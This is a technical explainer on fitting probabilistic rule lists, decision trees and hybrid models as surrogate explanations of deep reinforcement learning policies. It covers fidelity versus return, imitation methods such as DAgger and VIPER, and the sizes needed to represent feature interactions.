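# Probabilistic Rule Lists, Decision Trees and Hybrid Models as Explanations of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

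## What a surrogate explanation of a neural policy is

A surrogate explanation of a neural policy is a small, readable model, typically a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, that researchers fit to the choices of a trained neural network. The network still chooses the actions, and people read the surrogate to learn roughly how. This practice is part of explainable reinforcement learning, a branch of explainable machine learning. People who have to approve or rely on an agent's actions usually want some idea of what it will do, but nobody can follow several thousand interacting parameters from input to output.

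### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a *state*, a set of feature values such as distances and speeds, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, though many formulations discount later rewards. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action in each state.

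The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with good estimates of Q hardly needs a separate policy, because it can take the action with the highest estimate, a rule written out in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022). In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates Q or represents the policy itself, because there are too many states to tabulate.

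In a constructed example, a car can brake or coast. Its state has three features: the gap to the car ahead and the car's own speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the road is wet. The trained policy brakes when the gap is below the speed on a dry road, or below twice the speed on a wet one. With a gap of 0.6 and a speed of 0.4, the car coasts on a dry road and brakes on a wet one. The action score is Q(s, brake) − Q(s, coast), so a positive score means braking. We assume the score is speed − gap on a dry road and 2 × speed − gap on a wet one. This policy is the *teacher*, the model to be explained.

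### Explaining a network or training something readable

Researchers can also train a readable policy from the start instead of a neural network, so that the tree or rule set is itself the agent. The field calls this intrinsic explainability, and calls explanation after training post-hoc (*TREX*, 2026). A surrogate is a second model, so conclusions drawn from it apply to the agent only where the two models agree. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) grant that a surrogate can act well and match the network closely, but they point out that it explains only the approximation, not the network itself.

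In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin extended this worry into a general argument against surrogates. She argued that an approximate surrogate adds its own opacity and errors, so people should use readable models instead in high-stakes settings. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) accepts that preference "whenever possible" but notes that more complex models often predict better, and when people use those models, they still need to explain them.

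The distinction between a surrogate and a readable policy trained directly is not always clear in practice. Milani and colleagues describe a method that trains a soft tree directly, with smooth functions in place of yes/no tests, and then converts it into an ordinary tree that performs somewhat worse. The ordinary tree is readable, but it only approximates the soft tree, so the two may choose different actions.

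*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which shares its title with another work, covers papers up to 2024 and counts 238 that fall fully within the field. It lists 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions; these lists overlap and include some neighbouring work. Of the 176 works on whole policies, 88 involve readable policies, of which 54 were trained directly and 34 were fitted as surrogates.

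| Form of the surrogate | Works in Saulières's survey |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 17 |
| Graph | 9 |
| Program | 5 |
| Rules | 2 |
| Equation | 2 |

The rows add up to 35, one more than the stated total. Trees are by far the most common surrogates. Of the two rule-based surrogates, one attaches a linear model to each region of the state space and the other matches states to prototypes. As Saulières describes them, neither gives a probability for each action. There is therefore far less direct evidence for judging probabilistic rule lists as explanations of agents than for judging trees. Only 55 of the 238 papers included a user study, so most claims that a surrogate is readable are based on its small size.

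### Fidelity, return and size

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives a general method for choosing a surrogate g, which is to minimise L(g, h) + λR(g). Here h is the teacher, L measures how far g departs from h, R penalises size or another form of complexity, and λ sets how much mismatch the designer will accept for a simpler model. The formula comes from classification and leaves out return, a third quantity that reinforcement learning adds.

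*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's actions match the teacher's on a stated set of states. For discrete actions, it is usually the share of states in which both pick the same action, and *ReShap* (2026) reports this agreement separately from return. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, researchers measure an average error, such as the mean squared error in *ORCAID* (2026). The choice of states matters a good deal, because if the teacher takes the same action in all of them, a surrogate that always outputs that action scores 100% without explaining anything. *ReShap* omits one surrogate's result on two Atari games because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions.

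Most surrogates are only required to agree with their teacher on a sample of inputs, so they may differ from it elsewhere. Exact agreement on every input is possible for some teachers. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that an algorithm can compile a random forest, which is a vote among many trees, into one tree of minimal size with identical outputs. But even checking whether a given tree equals a given forest is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case.

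A surrogate's *return* is the reward it collects when it acts in the teacher's place. *ORCAID* reports it as a ratio to the teacher's return. A surrogate can match the teacher's return despite low fidelity if it disagrees often but only in states where the choice hardly matters, and it can have a low return despite high fidelity if it disagrees once, just before a collision. Return is the more useful measure for someone who wants to replace the network, and fidelity for someone who wants to understand it.

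*Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) includes an actual case similar to the braking example, a car-following agent with three state variables and two actions, accelerate and brake. A tree fitted to the agent's choices matched 96.5% of them on test data. Re-optimising the tree for reward then slightly improved its driving, but made it a weaker explanation of the original agent, because the new objective did not require it to match the agent's choices.

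*Size* needs a stated unit, because counts of rules, conditions, leaves and non-zero coefficients can rank the same models differently. The car-following trees averaged only 2.4 rules, but each rule was a nonlinear expression averaging 3.28 terms. Size is also only a proxy for readability, which has no agreed definition. Mern and colleagues accept either that a person can understand the cause of a decision or that a person can predict it. Trees extracted from trained policies are often too big for either. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) address this by testing cuts one at a time and re-running the policy after each to measure the effect on return.

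### Two things people call interaction

In the braking example, neither gap nor speed alone determines the action. It is natural to say that they "interact", but there are two separate facts here.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define two features of a function as interacting when the effect of changing one on the function's value depends on the value of the other. For smooth functions, this means the mixed second derivative is nonzero somewhere. If two features do not interact, the function can be written as a sum of two functions, one that does not depend on the first feature and one that does not depend on the second.

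On the dry road, the score is speed − gap. Raising the speed by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1 whatever the gap, so the score is additive, with no interaction between the two features. The *action* still depends on both features together, because it switches between braking and coasting where the score crosses zero, along the diagonal line gap = speed. At a gap of 0.45, raising the speed from 0.4 to 0.5 switches the action, but at a gap of 0.9 the same increase has no effect on it.

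On a wet road, however, the same 0.1 increase in speed adds 0.2 to the score. If wet is 1 for a wet road and 0 for a dry one, the full score is speed − gap + wet × speed. The last term is a true feature interaction between speed and wetness, and it does not involve gap.

Friedman and Popescu also give a statistic, H², for the fraction of variance in two features' joint effect that their separate effects do not capture. If gap and speed are spread evenly and independently over their ranges and half the roads are wet, H² is 0 for gap and speed and 1/13, about 8%, for speed and wetness.

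A rule list can contain an interaction between features only if some of its rules mention those features together. Such rules do not prove an interaction, however, since their effects may cancel in the whole model. When features are strongly correlated, a fitted model can even contain interactions that the target lacks. So a rule such as "speed above 0.5 and gap below 0.5" may only be a rough approximation of part of a diagonal boundary.

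### The same policy as a list, a tree and a hybrid

The following probabilistic rule list expresses the braking policy using thresholds on single features. The first rule whose condition holds applies, and the probabilities are the teacher's braking frequencies over the same even spread of states.

1. If speed > 0.5, brake with probability 0.875.
2. Else if the road is wet and gap < 0.5, brake with probability 0.75.
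3. Else brake with probability 0.25.

If the surrogate always takes the likelier action, it agrees with the teacher in 81% of states. If it draws its action from the stated probabilities, expected agreement drops to 70%. The teacher is deterministic, so the 0.875 means that the rule covers some states in which the car brakes and some in which it coasts, not that the car is unsure. A reader cannot tell those two situations apart from the list alone. The 81% also does not show which mistakes are serious. On a dry road with a gap of 0.05 and a speed of 0.45, this list coasts towards the car in front, which counts as one disagreement, the same as a mistake right on the boundary.

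The order of the rules in such a list matters because one input can satisfy several of them. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) gives two rules for a highway-driving agent, based on times to collision. The car goes right if the times are below 7.34 on the left, 5.96 ahead and 9.64 on the right, and it goes left if they are below 10.48, 4.23 and 3.5 respectively. Times of 5, 3 and 2 satisfy both rules, so without an order the rules don't determine which way the car goes.

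As a tree, the braking list looks like this:

- Speed > 0.5? If yes, brake.
- If no: is the road wet? If no, coast.
- If yes: gap < 0.5? If yes, brake; if no, coast.

This has four leaves and the same 81% fidelity. The list needed only three rules because its final "else" covers two separate leaves. Now allow oblique splits, tests on a weighted sum of features:

- Is the road wet? If yes, brake when 2 × speed − gap > 0, otherwise coast.
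- If no, brake when speed − gap > 0, otherwise coast.

This tree also has four leaves, and its fidelity is 100%. The gain comes from testing weighted sums of features and has little to do with the tree shape, since a three-rule list with the same tests is also exact. With single-feature thresholds, matching the diagonal more closely takes more and more rules or leaves.

A surrogate can keep the diagonal but drop the interaction. The additive score closest to the teacher's in squared error is 1.5 × speed − gap + 0.5 × wet − 0.25. It gives speed the same weight on every road, which is wrong on all of them, but still matches the teacher's action in 93% of states. In this example, that is 12 percentage points more than the small threshold list, even though the additive score omits the only true interaction. High fidelity is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate has kept a joint effect.

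A hybrid answers some states with rules and passes the rest to a network:

1. If the road is wet and speed > 0.5, brake.
2. Else if speed > 0.5 and gap < 0.5, brake.
3. Else if the road is dry, speed ≤ 0.5 and gap ≥ 0.5, coast.
4. Else use the teacher's network.

Fidelity is 100%, because the three rules are exact and the teacher handles everything else. The survey of combinatorial optimisation calls the share of cases that the readable part handles *transparency*, and here it is 50%. The other half consists of slow cars on wet roads, and of dry-road states where gap and speed are both high or both low. In these states, gap and speed have to be weighed against each other, and the rules don't explain how the teacher does this.

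### What "hierarchical tree" can mean

The trees above are hierarchical in that tests sit inside the branches of other tests, and each state follows one path to one leaf. Soft trees are also called hierarchical, and they descend from the *hierarchical mixture of experts*. In a mixture of experts, a gating function assigns weights to several small models, and the output is the weighted sum of their outputs. If each expert is replaced by another mixture, and this is repeated, the gates form a tree. *Dropout Regularization in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* (2018) explains that the state then follows every path at once, and the tree adds up the leaves' outputs, each weighted by its path.

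In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) simplify the experts so that each leaf holds the same probability distribution for every input. Each inner test uses a weighted sum of all the input features, so the splits are oblique as well as soft. On the dry road, a soft tree with a single test might take the braking branch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(speed − gap))). At a speed of 0.55 and a gap of 0.5, that gives 62% braking and 38% coasting, whereas a hard tree would always brake.

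Two similar terms refer to something other than surrogate explanations. The "policy trees" of Mern and colleagues branch over the actions an agent may take in future steps. Most of the 20 "hierarchical policies" in Saulières's survey divide a task into subtasks, with a separate policy for each.

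## How the teacher's choices are sampled and weighted

To fit a rule list, tree or hybrid, researchers need a dataset of states, each labelled with the action the teacher takes there. The labels are easy to get, because anyone with access to the trained network can query it as often as they like. Choosing the states is harder, because a small surrogate can't match its teacher everywhere, and the states chosen and their weights in the fit largely determine where the two agree.

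### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. The researcher runs the teacher, records the states it visits and the actions it takes, and trains the surrogate to classify each state by the teacher's action. Classification theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. That assumption fails once the surrogate acts for itself, because its own actions determine which states come next. A single mistake can lead it into a state the teacher never visits, where it has no training data and is likely to make further mistakes.

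Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound. Let J be a policy's expected total cost over an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the surrogate's error rate on the teacher's states. Then

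J(surrogate) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε, and the first mistake can at worst ruin the whole episode, for a loss of T, so the expected loss from mistakes is at most T²ε. Some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a case in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but later has to use its own previous prediction. With an error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 items, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes instead of 1.

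The bound is a weak guarantee. The total cost can never exceed T, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/T. For a tree that matches 96.5% of its teacher's choices, like the car-following tree described earlier, that happens when T exceeds 28 steps.

More data from the same teacher may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear steering controller on a human player's laps in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Extra laps didn't improve the controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained to copy a planning algorithm often got stuck against obstacles. The algorithm always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the controller hadn't learned what to do right next to one.

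Quadratic growth can be avoided. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) replaces the count of mistakes with the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the teacher's action. For a deterministic teacher, the resulting bound has no term for episode length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the surrogate's and the teacher's distributions over whole trajectories is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes and |Π| is the number of candidate policies.

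This analysis of behaviour cloning probably does not cover probabilistic rule lists, even though they output exactly the probabilities that log loss needs. As *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, it assumes that the teacher is itself one of the candidates, and a neural policy is very unlikely to equal any list of five rules. The problem is worse with continuous actions, where errors can compound exponentially and no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent it, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to learn a model of the environment from additional data that cover the teacher's behaviour well enough.

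### DAgger: labelling the surrogate's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects data where the surrogate actually goes:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and refit the surrogate on the whole set.
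5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best on validation data.

In step 2, the teacher can also choose some of the actions, with a probability that falls each round. This keeps a poor early surrogate from filling the dataset with irrelevant states, such as those where Mario is stuck in one place.

The bound becomes J(surrogate) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε_N + O(1), after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To derive the bound, Ross and colleagues replace the teacher with the surrogate one time step at a time, and each replacement adds at most u where the two disagree. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the loss grows only linearly with T. If one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, u is itself proportional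 to T and the growth is quadratic again.

The other quantity, ε_N, is the average loss of the best available surrogate on the states from all N rounds. The surrogate's form limits how low this loss can go, even with more data. For example, a four-leaf tree with single-feature thresholds will miss part of a diagonal boundary however many rounds DAgger runs.

In the kart game, 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, produced a controller that never fell off the track. An earlier method, which returned a random mixture of policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Mario, DAgger's controllers travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

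DAgger was designed to produce a policy that acts well, and its data may be less suitable for explaining one. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) object that some of the states DAgger adds may never occur under the teacher, yet they still affect the structure of the tree. A reader could then be studying rules for situations the agent never gets into, though those rules may be useful to someone who wants to know how the agent would behave after a disturbance.

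### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger in its basic form counts all mismatches equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the teacher's action values as well. Let V(s) be the return the teacher expects from state s. If the surrogate takes action a there, its loss is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, a),

the return lost by taking a once and then handing control back to the teacher. Averaged over the states the surrogate visits and multiplied by T, this loss equals the gap in return between teacher and surrogate exactly.

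Standard tree-fitting software can't minimise this loss directly, so Bastani and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. Every mismatch in state s costs V(s) − min Q(s, a), as if the surrogate had picked the worst action available. Their algorithm, *VIPER*, follows DAgger's loop, with the teacher choosing all actions in the first round. In each round it draws a new training set from the accumulated data, picking each state with probability proportional to

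w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

and fits a tree to that set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one split at a time. A later tree isn't necessarily better than an earlier one, so VIPER tests the trees from all rounds and returns the best.

The guarantee becomes J(surrogate) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε_N + Õ(1), where ε_N is now a weighted loss. The bound no longer includes the factor u, so it stays linear in T if the surrogate is accurate in the critical states. The proof only covers a version of VIPER with a convex loss. A decision tree's loss isn't convex, so Bastani and colleagues describe VIPER itself as a heuristic.

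For teachers that learn action probabilities and have no Q function, VIPER substitutes Q(s, a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the teacher's probability of choosing action a in state s. If V(s) is the value of the most likely action, the weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. With two actions, the weight is 0 if they are equally likely and about 4.6 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The substitution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which better actions get exponentially higher probabilities. For a teacher trained in another way, the weight may reflect how much the action probabilities differ rather than how much reward depends on the choice.

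In the braking example, the action score for dry-road states is speed − gap. Because there are only two actions, w(s) is the absolute value of that score. Suppose a recording of 100 states contains 95 copies of one dry-road state, A, and 5 copies of another, B.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and speed | 0.52 and 0.50 | 0.05 and 0.45 |
| Teacher's action | Coast | Brake |
| Weight (cost of the other action) | 0.02 | 0.40 |
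| Share of the recording | 95% | 5% |
| Expected share after resampling | 49% | 51% |

A surrogate with only one leaf has to choose a single action. If it is fitted to the original recording, it always coasts and matches the teacher 95% of the time. After resampling, it will tend to always brake, which matches the teacher only 5% of the time. Braking is slightly better by VIPER's measure, because its total loss is 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, while that of coasting is 5 × 0.40 = 2.0. A second leaf would remove the conflict, so the weights matter most when the surrogate is small, as it must be for people to read it. The weights would also distort a probabilistic rule, which would give braking a probability of 51%, although the teacher brakes in 5% of the recorded states.

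Weighting also changes how much a joint dependence counts. In the braking example, w(s) shrinks towards zero near the diagonal where gap and speed balance. The three-rule list from the previous section agrees with the teacher in 81% of states, but weighting each state by w(s) raises agreement to 94%. Most of the list's mistakes lie close to the diagonal, where the two actions are almost equally good. A designer who cares about return can reasonably ignore these mistakes, but they occur in the states where a reader can see that the teacher compares gap with speed.

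Bastani and colleagues construct a case where the two ways of counting rank two policies in opposite order. An agent on a line of states can collect a large reward by moving left and stepping down at the right place, or a slightly smaller one at the far right end. A policy that always moves left differs from the teacher in only one state but earns nothing, while one that always moves right differs almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the teacher. The paper presents this as an argument for VIPER's loss, and it is one if the aim is to act well, but the policy that always moves left describes the teacher far more accurately.

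### VIPER's results in 2018

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on standard benchmark tasks, including playing the table-tennis video game Pong, balancing a pole on a moving cart (cart-pole), and controlling a simulated running robot (half-cheetah).

| Task | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
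| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In Atari Pong, the tree used a few positions and velocities taken from the screen, while the teacher used the images themselves. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to match VIPER's perfect return. For a return of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459, so the weighting reduced the tree's size by a factor of about 27.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could verify, but such trees can still be too large for a person to read. The cart-pole tree has three nodes, a single test with two leaves, but other trees have 769 and 9,757 nodes. Verification also revealed a difference between surrogate and teacher that was not visible in the returns. The simplified Pong tree had a perfect score over 50 games, but the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and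 may miss the ball. The neural network did not fail from that position. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, which made its play safer but did not make it a better explanation of the network.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams of agents, with trees at most six levels deep. In a team, how harmful a bad action is depends on what the other agents do, so the weight is an average over their possible actions. Milani and colleagues evaluated the trees by performance because they intended to deploy them in place of the networks.

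### Later criteria

Three later methods change what the surrogate optimises. Li and colleagues introduced Dpic, *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) introduced FIPE, and *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) introduced EXPLAIN. Two of the methods use the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero or negative for every action if the teacher always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

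| Method | What it tries to minimise | Whose states it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Number of mismatches | Teacher's |
| DAgger | Number of mismatches | Teacher's and surrogate's |
| VIPER | Mismatches, each weighted by V(s) − min Q(s, a) | Teacher's and surrogate's |
| Dpic | Lost advantage, plus a penalty α per mismatch | Teacher's |
| FIPE | Lost return, plus a penalty on squared differences in action probability | Teacher's and surrogate's |
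| EXPLAIN | Lost advantage, plus a penalty on squared differences in action probability | Teacher's |

Dpic uses the actual loss from each action when choosing splits, whereas VIPER treats all wrong actions in a state alike. If gentle braking has a loss of 0.05 and coasting has a loss of 0.8, VIPER counts both as 0.8. At each node, Dpic adds up the loss from each action over the states there and picks the split that best separates states with different low-loss actions. It measures this separation by entropy, because comparing minimum losses can't rank the splits when both branches would keep the parent's action.

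Dpic's criterion and VIPER's loss come from the same identity, which holds exactly only on the surrogate's own states. Dpic applies it to the teacher's states, an approximation that works if the two policies are nearly the same. Li and colleagues found that the pure advantage criterion therefore needs large trees, and they added the mismatch penalty for small ones. On cart-pole with seven nodes, the average return was 112.5 for the pure criterion, 167.8 for behaviour cloning and 194.0 for the criterion with the penalty. With 31 nodes, the pure criterion was best, at 199.2.

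Across three control tasks and six tree sizes, one of Dpic's four versions had the highest return in 15 of 18 comparisons. This somewhat overstates Dpic's lead, because it had four versions in the comparison and the researchers chose α by return. In Atari Pong, with tree size limited to 80, Dpic matched VIPER's return and visited states more like the teacher's. The distance between its state distribution and the teacher's was 0.09, compared with 0.34 for VIPER. This distance does not measure how often the policies choose the same action.

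Liu and colleagues argue that VIPER favors reward over fidelity and that its resampling discards many useful states. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return for every difference between the surrogate's and the teacher's action probabilities, and keeps each round's new tree only if this combined score improves. They tested it on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. With three units on each side, FIPE's trees agreed with the teacher in 89% of choices, against 72% for DAgger and 66% for VIPER, and they also won more often. With eight units on each side, agreement was 79%, only two or three percentage points above the other methods, and FIPE's trees won 24% of battles. The penalty evidently can't make up for a tree that is unable to represent the policy.

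**EXPLAIN.** Dispoto and colleagues adapt an existing theorem to bound the return that a surrogate can lose. With γ as the discount factor applied to later rewards,

J(surrogate) − J(teacher) ≥ expected advantage − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) × D²,

where J is now expected return and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, summed over actions. For a typical γ of 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the guarantee is informative only if D is below about 0.014. A single state in which two deterministic policies disagree gives D = 2. The bound thus motivates the method but promises nothing about a surrogate small enough to read. In practice, EXPLAIN replaces D² with a sum of squared differences and lets the user set its weight.

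EXPLAIN works from a fixed recording, which helps when the teacher can't be queried further. In a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of them equivalent, the advantage term raised the average return and made it less variable. In a task where a car must build momentum to leave a valley, behaviour cloning alone was enough.

The surrogate in these tests is a linear model with a weight for each feature and action, not a list or a tree. In a financial trading task, where the teacher was an ensemble of trees rather than a neural network, the surrogate reduced the strategy to buying when the volume of the best buying offers exceeds that of the best selling offers, and selling when it is lower. This decision depends only on the difference between the two volumes, just as the dry-road decision depends only on the difference between gap and speed. A linear score can express such a difference, but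 it cannot express a true interaction like the wet-road term unless its inputs include the product of the two features.

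## How large a list or tree must be to express joint effects of features

Better sampling and weighting cannot make a surrogate match its teacher if the surrogate is too small to represent the teacher's policy. The size it needs depends on the structure of the policy and on the tests that a rule or node may use. For some policies a list needs far fewer parts than a tree, and for others both must be very large unless a single test can combine several features.

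### What k conditions per rule can express

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, studied rule lists over n yes/no features, such as "the road is wet", with two possible outcomes. Each rule joins at most k conditions with "and", and a default applies if no rule does. He compared these lists with three other forms:

- a tree of depth k, which makes at most k tests on any path
- a k-DNF formula, which is an "or" of groups, each joining at most k conditions with "and"
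- a k-CNF formula, which is an "and" of groups, each joining at most k conditions with "or"

For any k below n, the lists can express everything that each of the other forms (k-DNF formulas, k-CNF formulas and trees of depth k) can, and more. Most of the proof consists of simple conversions. A k-DNF formula can be written as a list in which each group becomes a rule for braking and the default is coasting. A k-CNF formula is the negation of a k-DNF formula, so swapping the two outcomes throughout the list for that k-DNF formula gives a list for the k-CNF formula. A tree of depth k is equivalent to a k-DNF formula with one group for each braking leaf, because the path to a leaf consists of at most k conditions joined by "and".

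The extra power comes from the order of the rules. Adapted to the car, one of Rivest's examples is this list, in which every rule has a single condition:

1. If the road ahead is clear, coast.
2. Else if the road is wet, brake.
3. Else if the car is fast, brake.
4. Else coast.

In an unordered list, a braking rule needs two conditions, such as "not clear and wet". Rivest describes an ordered list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. The drawback for a reader is that rule 2 means "brake on wet roads" only when rule 1 doesn't apply.

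*Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) repairs a false step in Rivest's proof by proving a stronger result. In its example, the outcome equals the first feature, except that it flips when all the other features are on. With five features, a list can express this policy using nine rules of at most two conditions each, plus a default. Any DNF or CNF formula for the same policy needs at least one term or clause that mentions every feature, and this holds for five or more features. So a list can express a joint effect of all the features even though none of its rules mentions more than two, and a reader who looks for interactions one rule at a time would miss it.

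Rivest's conversion gives rules as long as the tree's paths, but a standard argument gives shorter ones. In any tree with L leaves, at least one leaf is no more than log₂ L tests from the top. Making that leaf the first rule, cutting it out of the tree, and repeating with what remains produces a list of L − 1 rules and a default, with at most log₂ L conditions in each rule. A tree with 64 leaves becomes at most 63 rules of at most six conditions, even if some of its paths are 40 tests long.

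This second conversion also works for probabilistic rule lists, because each rule can keep its leaf's probabilities. In Rivest's version, one default replaces all the coasting leaves. In a probabilistic list, a default can replace only leaves that have the same probabilities, as it did in the braking example.

### Why trees repeat their subtrees

Converting a list into a tree can make the model much larger. Suppose a car has two pairs of sensors, and it brakes if both sensors in either pair detect an obstacle. We can write this condition as (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4). A list needs two rules and a default to express it. The natural tree starts with x1. If x1 is off, the tree still has to check the second pair, which takes a subtree with three leaves. It also has to check the second pair if x1 is on and x2 is off. Branches of a tree can't rejoin, so the tree needs two copies of this subtree.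 With the leaf for "x1 and x2", that makes seven leaves.

Each further pair roughly doubles the tree, because everything after a pair must appear twice. With m pairs, the natural tree has 2^(m+1) − 1 leaves, so ten pairs need 2,047 leaves, compared with ten rules and a default in a list.

Changing the order of the tests can't avoid this growth. There are 2^m states in which exactly one sensor of each pair is on, and the car coasts in all of them. Any two of these states differ in some pair, with the first sensor on in one state and the second on in the other. If the two states ended at the same leaf, the path to it couldn't have tested either sensor, since the test would have separated the states. But then switching on both sensors in either state would lead to the same leaf, although the car should now brake. Each of the 2^m states therefore needs its own leaf, so a tree for ten pairs needs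 at least 1,024 leaves.

Pagallo, in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, calls this the replication problem. Her example is (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4 and x5), for which the smallest tree has eight tests. The tree needs only four if one node can test "x1 and x2" together, and only two if another node can also test "x3 and x4 and x5" together. The resulting tree is a rule list, because one branch of every test leads directly to an outcome.

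Replication also makes the tree harder to learn. In the four-sensor example, if each sensor is on in half of 1,000 independent states, one copy of the second-pair subtree receives about 500 states and the other about 250. The algorithm has to learn the same pattern separately from each group. With more pairs, the groups get smaller, and Pagallo notes that the algorithm may then pick the wrong test or stop too early.

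Her remedy, an algorithm called FRINGE, builds an ordinary tree, combines the last two tests above each positive leaf into a new feature, and then rebuilds the tree with these features available. In one experiment the target was an "or" of ten groups of conditions, and the final tree had ten nodes, each testing exactly one of those groups. *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning* (Pagallo and Haussler, 1990) presents two methods of this kind, which again beat a standard tree algorithm on small random formulas.

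### Three policies and their sizes

Sensor readings and other yes/no features suit rules well. Distances and speeds are harder to handle because a rule or tree that tests one feature at a time can only split the state space parallel to its axes. The sizes in this table were calculated directly for constructed policies and are not published results. For the two braking policies, gap and speed are assumed to be spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1.

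| Policy | Leaves with single-feature tests | Rules, not counting the default | Leaves with oblique splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-road braking, at most 1% error | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Braking on dry and wet roads, at most 1% error | 77 | 39 | 4 |
| Parity of ten yes/no features, exact | 1,024 | 512 | 11 |

The rules use single-feature conditions, like the trees in the second column. The trees with oblique splits are exact in all three cases.

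**The dry-road diagonal.** Single-feature tests can only approximate the dry-road boundary, gap = speed, with a staircase. Divide the speed range into k equal intervals, and in each one brake if the gap is below the speed at the middle of the interval. The staircase and the diagonal then enclose two small triangles per interval, each with two sides of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²). Over all k intervals, the error is

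k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

Reducing the error to 1% therefore takes 25 steps. The corresponding tree has 50 leaves, two for each interval, and the corresponding list has 25 braking rules of the form "speed above a and gap below b". A tree with a single oblique split on speed − gap represents the boundary exactly with two leaves.

The tree contains 49 tests and the list contains 49 conditions, since its first rule needs only one. The list looks half as big only because its size is counted in rules. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) gives a reason to count conditions as well. It bounds the *VC dimension* of rule lists, which is the largest number of states to which the lists can assign two outcomes in every possible combination. For lists of k rules with at most z conditions each, chosen from d yes/no features, the required sample size depends on kz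 × ln(2ed/z), where e is about 2.718. Longer rules therefore add flexibility in much the same way as more rules do.

The number of leaves a staircase needs grows quickly as more features enter the sum. Suppose the teacher brakes when the gap is below the average of the car's speed and a third feature, such as the speed at which the gap is closing, scaled from 0 to 1, so that the boundary is a sloping plane. A k-by-k grid over the two speeds, with one gap threshold in each cell, has an error of 1/(6k). Reducing the error to 1% therefore takes a 17-by-17 grid, which has 578 leaves at two per cell. A better arrangement might need fewer leaves, but a single oblique split still represents the boundary exactly.

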